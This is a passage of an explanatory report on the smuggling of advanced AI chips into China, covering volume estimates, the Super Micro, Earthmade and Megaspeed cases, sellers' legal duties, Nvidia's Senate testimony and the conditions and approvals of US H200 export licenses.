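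Rising imports into a transit country are weaker evidence. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That category includes laptops as well as AI servers, and many of the servers may have stayed in Malaysian data centers. TrendForce (2025) notes that the final destination of Malaysia's GPU imports is unclear.

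### Inferring chips from Chinese models

The newest method is to look for traces of the hardware in finished AI models. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Training does not erase the pattern completely. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and hardware layout for matches with the published weights of Chinese models. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell chips. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

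DePue then estimated how many chips each training run needed by dividing the run's total computation by what one chip can do in two to three months. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, an older model, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. For five of the Blackwell models, the best estimates add up to 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or about 17,000 to 23,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

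This estimate undercounts the chips these companies use, because it covers only final training runs and leaves out experiments and the chips that serve customers. It could also be far higher than the number of smuggled chips, since the companies may have rented the chips outside China. Unemployment Labs says the evidence does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export controls. The method is even less useful for the older Hopper generation, because the H100 and H200 leave the same fingerprint as the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until the October 2023 rules.

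### Why the estimates differ

The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets where available. The CNAS and ChinaTalk figures come from Epoch AI's restatement, so the CNAS median is 136,000 chips rather than 140,000.

| Source | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
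| Financial Times | About three months of 2025 | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on their total computing power, which also depends on the mix of chips. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67% of smuggled chips were from the Hopper generation, while Epoch AI assumed 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. In Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by 66% between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

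The estimates of chip numbers share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took its range for vendors' sales in 2024 from CNAS. All three rely on many of the same news reports. If the brokers those journalists met were unrepresentative, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's way of combining its two methods also affects the result. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the seller-based median of 700,000 than to the case-based median of 530,000, even though Epoch AI gives the case-based estimate more weight. This happens because each method allows a small chance of a very large total, and averaging the simulated results pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, raising the bottom to 290,000, which is higher than that of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000).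 That is hard to justify when the methods share sources. Epoch AI also seems too confident in calling it almost certain that the true figure exceeds 300,000, since the alleged total falls to 171,000 without Megaspeed's missing chips.

Still, the trade is clearly much larger than experts once expected. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands. It also gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024, but its later median estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

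### The black market's share of China's supply

According to Epoch AI, the chips in the alleged cases alone have about a quarter as much computing power as the chips that China imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal supply of 1.1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The black market's share of the total would be about 20% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, roughly a third at the median, and about 58% at the top.

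*Geopolitics of AI*, another Epoch AI project, uses customs and production data and finds that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. The smuggling estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's stock, which is again close to a third of China's share. Both figures come from Epoch AI, so this comparison only checks that they are consistent.

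Smugglers probably brought about three times as much computing power into China as Nvidia supplied through legal H20 sales before the April 2025 restriction. Epoch AI estimates those sales at almost $18 billion and around 220,000 H100-equivalents. This comparison understates the H20's usefulness for inference, because H100-equivalents don't account for memory bandwidth.

Smuggling also looks large compared with China's own production. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Measured by total processing performance, those chips would equal about 130,000 H100-equivalents if all were the older 910B and 300,000 if all were the 910C. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling that year is 480,000 H100-equivalents.

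CNAS estimated a much lower share for 2024. Its median estimates were that smuggled chips provided 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the computing power for inference (range 1% to 30%). China had an unusually large alternative supply at the time, including enough TSMC-made silicon for Huawei to build at least 750,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate also covers 2025, when smugglers were moving far more powerful chips.

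None of these estimates covers smuggling in 2026, the first year of licensed H200 sales. Epoch AI notes that looser controls and the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations could reduce the trade, but it does not predict whether the trade will grow or shrink.

### Records that would settle the count

Random checks of exported servers would help estimate the detection rate. More court cases would not, because a rise in cases can mean either more smuggling or better policing. If BIS picked 300 exported servers at random from its shipping records and could not find 15, it could estimate that 5% of all exported servers were missing, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The real margin would be wider, because servers sold to the same buyer tend to disappear together. Inspecting suspicious buyers may catch more smugglers, but it cannot show how common smuggling is.

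BIS already has some of the records it would need. Exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves the United States. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see these filings, but the public cannot. Foreign data centers that BIS has approved as "validated end users" must also keep inventory logs, which the general rules do not require, and report to BIS twice a year. If other large buyers had to do the same, BIS could match the serial numbers of chips sold against those of chips still in place. CNAS has proposed that owners also notify BIS of every reexport and change of ownership, which would help BIS tell lawful resales from missing chips.

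Showing that the missing chips are in China would require other evidence, such as serial numbers from Chinese data centers or the individual import declarations behind the $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia. BIS is unlikely to get either, since Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations in China. Malaysia's export declarations may be easier to obtain. Matching them with records of which servers entered Malaysia could show how much of the trade gap consists of AI chips.

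## How smuggling routes work and who was in a position to notice

Prosecutors describe much the same smuggling route in many cases. A broker with customers in China finds a company in a country where the sale is allowed. This front company orders servers from a builder or reseller and signs papers naming itself, or another acceptable party, as the user. The servers travel to a transit hub such as Malaysia or Singapore. Someone there repacks them or changes the paperwork and ships them to China without a US license.

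The first half of a smuggling route usually looked legal. Until November 2026, exporters could ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a license, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another restricted country. No official had to approve the sale, so the companies along the route were the main safeguard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended these license-free sales by requiring licenses for those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion."

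An American seller can also be part of the scheme. Fortune (2025) reported a Florida case in which one defendant owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a separate alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand. A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling in an investigation the Department of Justice calls Operation Gatekeeper.

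Several parties along a smuggling route can see warning signs, but each sees only part of the operation. The examples in the table come from the three cases below and the Malaysian seizures. Most of the conduct is alleged.

| Party | What it could have noticed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Server builder | A customer buying more servers than it could house | Super Micro |
| Bank | Shipping companies paying a reseller $176 million | Earthmade |
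| Logistics company | Branded servers going into unmarked boxes | Super Micro |
| Customs in the transit country | Servers declared as ordinary components | Malaysian seizures |
| Chip designer | Fewer chips at a customer's sites than it had imported | Megaspeed |
| BIS | Replicas in place of working servers | Super Micro |

The logistics company probably had the clearest view, because its workers handled the boxes, but it had little reason to ask questions, since it was working for the buyer. The server builder had more reason to ask, and in the Super Micro case its compliance staff did.

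### Super Micro: $2.5 billion of servers and thousands of replicas

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men tied to Super Micro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer."

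The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

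Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China all went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a license for such shipments.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, managing access during audits and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

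Those leases mattered because this many servers are hard to run unnoticed. $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers at $300,000 each. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so together they would need roughly 83 megawatts, plus power for cooling. A supplier could have asked the customer's landlord or electricity company whether the customer had that much power, and the answer would have been harder to fake than a lease the customer provided.

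When Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them replicas. The Department of Justice says thousands of these "dummy" servers stood in for machines that had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Detecting the replicas in August would not have stopped the $510 million of servers, which had left about three months earlier.

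Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes him a possible witness for prosecutors, but it does not establish the guilt of Liaw or Chang. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

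Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the men deceived the company and broke its rules. Super Micro cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. The allegation that the men staged replicas for the company's auditors supports Liang's account. But Liaw sat on the board, so the alleged deception came at least partly from the company's leadership.

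On December 8, 2026, prosecutors brought a new version of the indictment that adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. This military connection makes the case more serious, but it does not show that the servers were for missile work.

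### Earthmade: an American reseller and its paymasters

The second case involves a much smaller company, Earthmade Computer, a technology reseller near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he faces a three-count indictment over servers containing American GPUs.

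Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that in 2023 and 2024, Lui and others allegedly used Earthmade to buy restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and reexported them to China without licenses. They allegedly filed false documents naming acceptable users and destinations. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

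Earthmade, the American reseller, allegedly played the same role that Company-1 did for the Super Micro defendants. It would have looked like a domestic customer to its suppliers, and a sale within the United States needs no export license. To notice any smuggling, a supplier would have had to ask where the servers were going next.

The payments were a clearer warning. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods, so when they pay for the goods, the real buyer may be someone else. Earthmade's bank could see these payments, but it may have known little about the servers or the export rules.

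The indictment alleges that Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. If each held eight GPUs, that would be more than 8,500 chips, about four times as many as DeepSeek disclosed using to train V3.

The announcement is less clear about who received the servers. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government," but the other officials quoted said only that the servers went to China. If the FBI official is right, the case is evidence that state buyers, not just private AI companies, were getting chips this way. Lui was due to be arraigned on the day of his arrest, and the charges are still allegations.

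### Megaspeed: a real cloud company with missing chips

Megaspeed is harder to judge because it runs real data centers. According to the Bloomberg figures described earlier, about 50,000 of the Nvidia GPUs it imported, more than a third, are unaccounted for. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would be worth $1.25 billion.

A company with no data center needs replicas or false leases to explain where its chips are. A working cloud company can show inspectors thousands of chips in use, so they have to count the chips and compare the total with purchase records. Even if Megaspeed had Chinese customers, that would not have shown whether it was smuggling chips. Until November 2026, a company outside China could generally rent its chips to Chinese customers over a network, but it needed a license to ship them there.

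The US government began looking into Megaspeed long before the public heard about it. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

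Justice then took the lead in the criminal investigation, according to the joint statement. But the New York Times had reported a week earlier that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On November 12, 2026, it said it had cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete census could explain the gap. Because Megaspeed is paying the firm that will lead it, the census would be convincing only if it matched serial numbers against sales records and showed what happened to any chips that had left.

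Eleven days later, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exports need a special license. It cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diversion. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. The rule requires a license for every item covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

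Singapore has not found enough to prosecute anyone at Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the authorities had investigated Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution," according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating the company for possible breaches of Singaporean law. A reexport that violates American rules is not automatically a crime in Singapore, so her release does not settle the American case.

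The December 8 indictment is the first known criminal case to involve Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Shao of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, including for Megaspeed, and puts the number at more than 1,000. The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed.

Epoch AI counts Super Micro and Megaspeed, the two largest cases on its list, separately. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, those servers are counted twice, and estimates of the black market will need correcting.

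### What the law expects a seller to know

A company that ships a chip straight to China without the required license breaks the rules whether or not it understood them. If a customer later sends the chip there, the company's responsibility depends on whether it had "knowledge" of the diversion.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

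Suppose a builder is about to sell 500 servers to a new cloud company in Malaysia. If an email reveals that the servers are going to Shenzhen, the builder knows. If the buyer has no data center, pays through a shipping company and will not say where the servers will run, a builder that ships anyway is ignoring warning signs, and officials could treat it as having known. But if the buyer supplies a fake but convincing lease and photographs, the builder is probably not liable.

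BIS guidance generally lets a seller rely on what its customer says if there are no warning signs. The law therefore punishes a company more readily for ignoring a suspicious answer than for failing to ask.

This can give a reseller a financial reason not to ask. A reseller with a 5% margin on a $10 million order would earn $500,000. Asking for the buyer's electricity contract costs almost nothing, but if the buyer cannot produce one, the reseller has a warning sign on file and must resolve it or give up the $500,000. If the reseller never asks and the servers disappear, officials have to show that it knew or deliberately avoided finding out, which is hard when the paperwork looked ordinary.

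Nvidia has less reason than a small reseller to accept a doubtful order. When demand exceeds supply, it can sell the same chips to someone else, and a scandal could lose it far more money than one customer brings in. A salesperson may still care more about closing the deal. Super Micro's compliance team allegedly faced this problem when the company's own executives tried to get its holds removed.

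BIS guidance warns that an employee's knowledge can be attributed to the company, which matters in the Super Micro case. If the allegations are true, a senior vice president who also sat on the board knew where the servers were going. Super Micro's best argument is that he was working against its controls and hiding the facts from the people responsible for applying them. But the company also received the revenue from the sales, which weakens that argument.

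A company that looks harder for diverted chips can increase its own legal risk. Nvidia says it has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Once a tool like this shows that a customer's chips are missing or in the wrong country, Nvidia can no longer say it had no warning. This gives BIS a reason to reward companies that report what they find.

The November 2026 rule partly changes the incentive. Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect Chinese ownership, to comply with its new controls on remote access. A company that skips these checks can no longer rely on the absence of warning signs. The new licenses for the five higher-risk countries also involve an official in the first half of the route again. But customers whose headquarters or parent company is in the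 United States are exempt from those licenses if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also would not have made it easier for a supplier to notice a domestic reseller exporting its purchases, as Earthmade allegedly did.

An Entity List designation leaves less to a seller's judgment. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS listed the company only 17 months later. Nvidia's private list did not bind other suppliers, who could still sell to Megaspeed if they had no knowledge of diversion and needed no license for the destination. Now any supplier covered by US rules needs a license, whatever it believes about the company.

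### Nvidia's account, from May 2025 to the Senate

Jensen Huang was wrong when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, since The Information had described eight smuggling networks the year before. If the Super Micro allegations are right, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers were on their way to China that month, though Huang may not have known about them.

Huang had at least one possible source of information about Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). BIS made its broader request to Nvidia in May 2025, the month of Huang's statement. Neither request proves that chips were going to China, since investigators also ask for records about companies they later clear.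 But a request about a particular customer is a reason for a seller to look more closely at that customer before shipping it anything else.

Huang acknowledged smuggling to senators on December 3, 2026, but said in his written testimony that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent media reports had raised further questions and Nvidia would keep investigating.

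That statement could be true without clearing Nvidia. It concerns what the company believed, but the legal test also covers a seller that chose to disregard a high probability of smuggling. It also concerns only Nvidia's own customers, while many of its chips reach users through server builders and resellers, whose customers Nvidia may never deal with.

Nvidia's stronger defense is that in June 2025 it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, within about a month of BIS's request and well before BIS itself restricted the company. Huang also argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the government and industry have to share information. The Super Micro case supports him, since a company's auditors cannot easily detect thousands of replicas, especially if its own managers are helping to stage them.

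Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected this account. In the transcript Hendrix published, she accused Huang of justifying chip sales to China by having "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors, and perhaps to regulators. She argued that he had put national security at risk for years for profit. Huang's May 2025 statement was wrong, but to show that he lied, Warren would need evidence of what he knew when he made it.

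If Nvidia received the first records request in late 2024, it may have had about six months' warning before it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Records of what it sold Megaspeed in that time, and what its compliance staff wrote about the company, would be better evidence than Huang's recollection. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter so that the committee could establish "who knew what and when they knew it."

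Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang could have made it harder for his staff to challenge the Megaspeed account, since he was Nvidia's chief executive while she ran Megaspeed, a customer under investigation. Anything he learned from her about where the chips were going might also count as Nvidia's knowledge. He testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Neither denial addresses whether the relationship affected how Nvidia vetted Megaspeed.

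Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang, the chief executive. The board committee may be the most useful of these changes if compliance staff can bring it concerns about a customer without going through him.

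## Setting the conditions and choosing the buyers

The front companies in the smuggling cases could buy chips without asking any official. But an exporter must apply to BIS before selling H200s to China, and BIS can refuse if it doubts the buyer or objects to the quantity. How much this protects the United States depends on what BIS requires exporters to prove and how closely it examines the buyers.

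### What exporters certify, and who can check

Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews an application to sell chips to China case by case if the exporter provides nine certifications or commits to providing them before export. Otherwise, BIS reviews it under a presumption of denial. BIS can therefore approve a license before it has all the evidence, although the exporter must supply the rest before the chips leave the United States.

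The table groups the certifications by subject and adds the 25% charge, which the government imposes separately.

| Condition | Who vouches for it | Who can check before shipment | Who can check afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Exporter and a US laboratory | The laboratory, by sampling | BIS, from the laboratory's results |
| American customers first | Exporter | BIS, from order books | American customers whose orders are late |
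| Cap at 50% of US shipments | Exporter | BIS, from export filings and the seller's US sales figures | BIS, from the same records |
| 25% charge | Importer, who declares the value | US customs | US customs, by audit |
| No military use or user | Exporter | BIS and other departments, by vetting the buyer | BIS, if China allows a visit |
| Customer checks and site security | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, mostly on paper | BIS, if China allows a visit |
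| List of remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, against its lists of barred parties | Whoever can see the buyer's customer records |

BIS has promised to confirm the certifications "routinely," by any method it considers appropriate. It can check the chip, the quantity and the payment from within the United States, but to check most of the conditions on the buyer, it has to start from what the buyer told the exporter.

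### The chip

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes its TPP about 20,900, just under the limit. BIS appears to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. The rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, which affects how well chips work together in a large cluster, but exporters must report it.

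A laboratory must confirm the chips' stated performance before every shipment. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. The laboratory picks a representative sample from each batch to test. Its fees give it a reason to please the exporter, but BIS can withdraw its qualification at any time and for any reason.

Testing makes it harder to pass off a more powerful chip as an H200, but it doesn't stop a buyer from giving real H200s to someone else, which is probably the more likely problem.

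The rule also discourages chip makers from designing another chip just for China, like the H20. BIS's summary limits eligibility to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The legal text of the conditions omits this requirement, but the cap has a similar effect. It limits shipments to China to half of what American customers have received, so a chip sold only in China would have a cap of zero.

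### The quantity

The exporter must certify that the Chinese order won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that the order won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

A delay is easier to prove than diverted factory capacity, because an American customer whose chips arrive late can complain. Proving diversion depends on knowing what TSMC would have made instead. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so if Americans want more Blackwells than Nvidia can supply, one could argue that almost any new H200 displaces a Blackwell. BIS would have to read production contracts to judge this, and even those may not settle it.

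The cap limits the total TPP of a given chip model exported to China to half the total TPP of that model shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS explains the rule in terms of product shipped instead of TPP, but for a single model the two measures give the same limit.

Suppose American customers have received one million H200s since the model went on sale. At a TPP of 15,832 each, those chips total 15.8 billion. China's allowance is half of that, 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. If exporters have already sent 350,000 to China, a new license can cover at most 150,000. If American customers then buy another 200,000, China's allowance grows by 100,000. The count runs from the model's launch, so the allowance never shrinks, even when Americans retire their chips.

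BIS has good records of the Chinese shipments in this calculation but not of the American ones. Exporters file a record of every shipment to China, and only BIS can add up the filings of all the companies that sell a model. Sales within the United States need no such filing, so BIS depends on the seller's figures for the American total. A seller could inflate that total by including chips that American cloud companies bought for data centers abroad, which the rule does not allow. If a domestic reseller secretly sent H200s to China, as Earthmade allegedly did with other servers, the seller would probably count them as American shipments by mistake. Every two smuggled chips would then allow one more to be exported to China legally.

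### The buyer

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no barred party will take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. Barred parties include companies on the Entity List and "military end users," which covers armed forces and organizations whose activities are meant to support military uses. BIS can check names against a list in minutes, but judging whether a civilian company supports military work is much harder, especially since many civilian firms win contracts from China's military.

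The buyer's own safeguards matter because many Chinese buyers will rent out the chips. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and submit it to BIS, along with a description of the physical security at the buyer's site. BIS calls for "rigorous" customer checks in its explanation, but the legal text requires only a description of them, so a buyer could describe excellent procedures and then ignore them.

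The exporter must also list intended cloud customers located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, and any whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The list may be short for a buyer that trains its own models, but it could be very long and soon out of date for Alibaba or Tencent, which run large public clouds. The rule does not set a schedule for updating the list.

Cloud companies also must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any end user the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could then download them. Alibaba regularly publishes its models' weights, so it would be violating the condition unless it trains those models on other chips or BIS has permitted publication.

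Most of these safeguards apply only to the final recipient, but chips may first pass through a firm that builds them into servers. The exporter must confirm that this firm is not a barred party, but the rule does not require a description of the firm's security. This is a weakness because the firm handles the chips before they reach the site whose security BIS has reviewed.

### No proof of location after delivery

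The rule does not require anyone to prove where the chips are after delivery. Neither the exporter nor the buyer has to keep a list of serial numbers, report on the chips every few months or let inspectors in. The closest requirement is that the exporter submit a description of the buyer's physical security before the chips leave.

BIS may have added such duties to individual licenses. It has also promised to confirm the certifications, which could justify a visit. But the published conditions don't require a buyer to tell anyone if it later loses track of its chips. The location verification that Senator Cotton and Representative Huizenga want would address this gap.

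### How the government collects its 25%

AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) describes the charge as a tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. The chips arrive from Taiwan, the importer declares their value to US customs and pays the duty, the laboratory tests a sample, and the exporter ships them to China. The duty on a $25,000 chip is $6,250. The testing requirement and the presumption of denial for direct shipments from Taiwan keep sellers from avoiding the tariff lawfully.

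If customs valued the chips at Nvidia's selling price, the charge on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would have raised about $600 million, far more than the $9 million implied by the H20 deal. The charge may deter a few buyers by making the H200 more expensive, but otherwise it does little for security. It gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

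As a side effect, the tariff gives officials an independent count of imported chips, from customs records, which they can compare with the export filings.

### What BIS approved

License records are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release some. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

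Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China, according to a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications. In one application, filed 11 days after Trump announced the policy, Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent.

The approved total is close to the cap, which CNAS estimated in January at about 890,000 H200-equivalents. BIS may have approved chips until it reached the limit, in which case the cap was the condition that mattered most. The match could also be a coincidence, since CNAS had to guess how many H200s American customers had bought and an MI325X counts for more than one H200. Either way, approving a quarter of the chips requested does not show that BIS was strict about buyers, because sellers had asked for almost four times as many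 chips as CNAS thought the cap would permit.

The committee singled out four buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |

Together they account for 272,000 chips, less than a third of the total. Later reporting suggests that the approvals grew or changed after May. People familiar with the licenses told the New York Times in November that BIS had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s. They said Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business could each buy tens of thousands, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). For BYD, that is several times the figure in the May records.

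Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four companies appear on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. The January rule bars sales to companies that are on BIS's Entity List or meet BIS's definition of a military end user. BIS can therefore approve sales to a company that the Pentagon considers military without breaking its own rule, though it ought to be able to explain why it disagrees with the Pentagon.

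Timing explains part of the overlap. The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which doesn't name the companies. Tencent cannot be one of them, because the Pentagon listed it in January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the list at that time, so any of the three may be among them.

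For companies added to the Pentagon's list later, it matters whether BIS reviewed their licenses again, because BIS can suspend or revoke a license and most of the chips had not yet shipped. The January rule does not require a new review when another department decides that a buyer has military ties. Adding that requirement would create little work, since officials would only have to compare new names on the Pentagon's list with a few dozen license holders.

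Pressure from a senior official may also have weakened the reviews. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over the objections of other departments. A senior official may have good reasons to overrule objections, and the report does not establish that Kessler was wrong about any particular buyer. But the other departments' review is one of the few checks on a buyer that does not depend on the exporter or the buyer, so overruling it leaves BIS relying more heavily on what those companies say.

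### Two approved companies with empty offices

New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS approved to build H200s into servers, gives its address as an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. When New York Times reporters went there, they found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish edition of the investigation, reports that the building's directory did not list the company and the park's management office had no record of it.

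New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026, so it started only about six months before Trump announced the H200 policy. Chinese corporate records connect two of its main owners to companies linked to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond.

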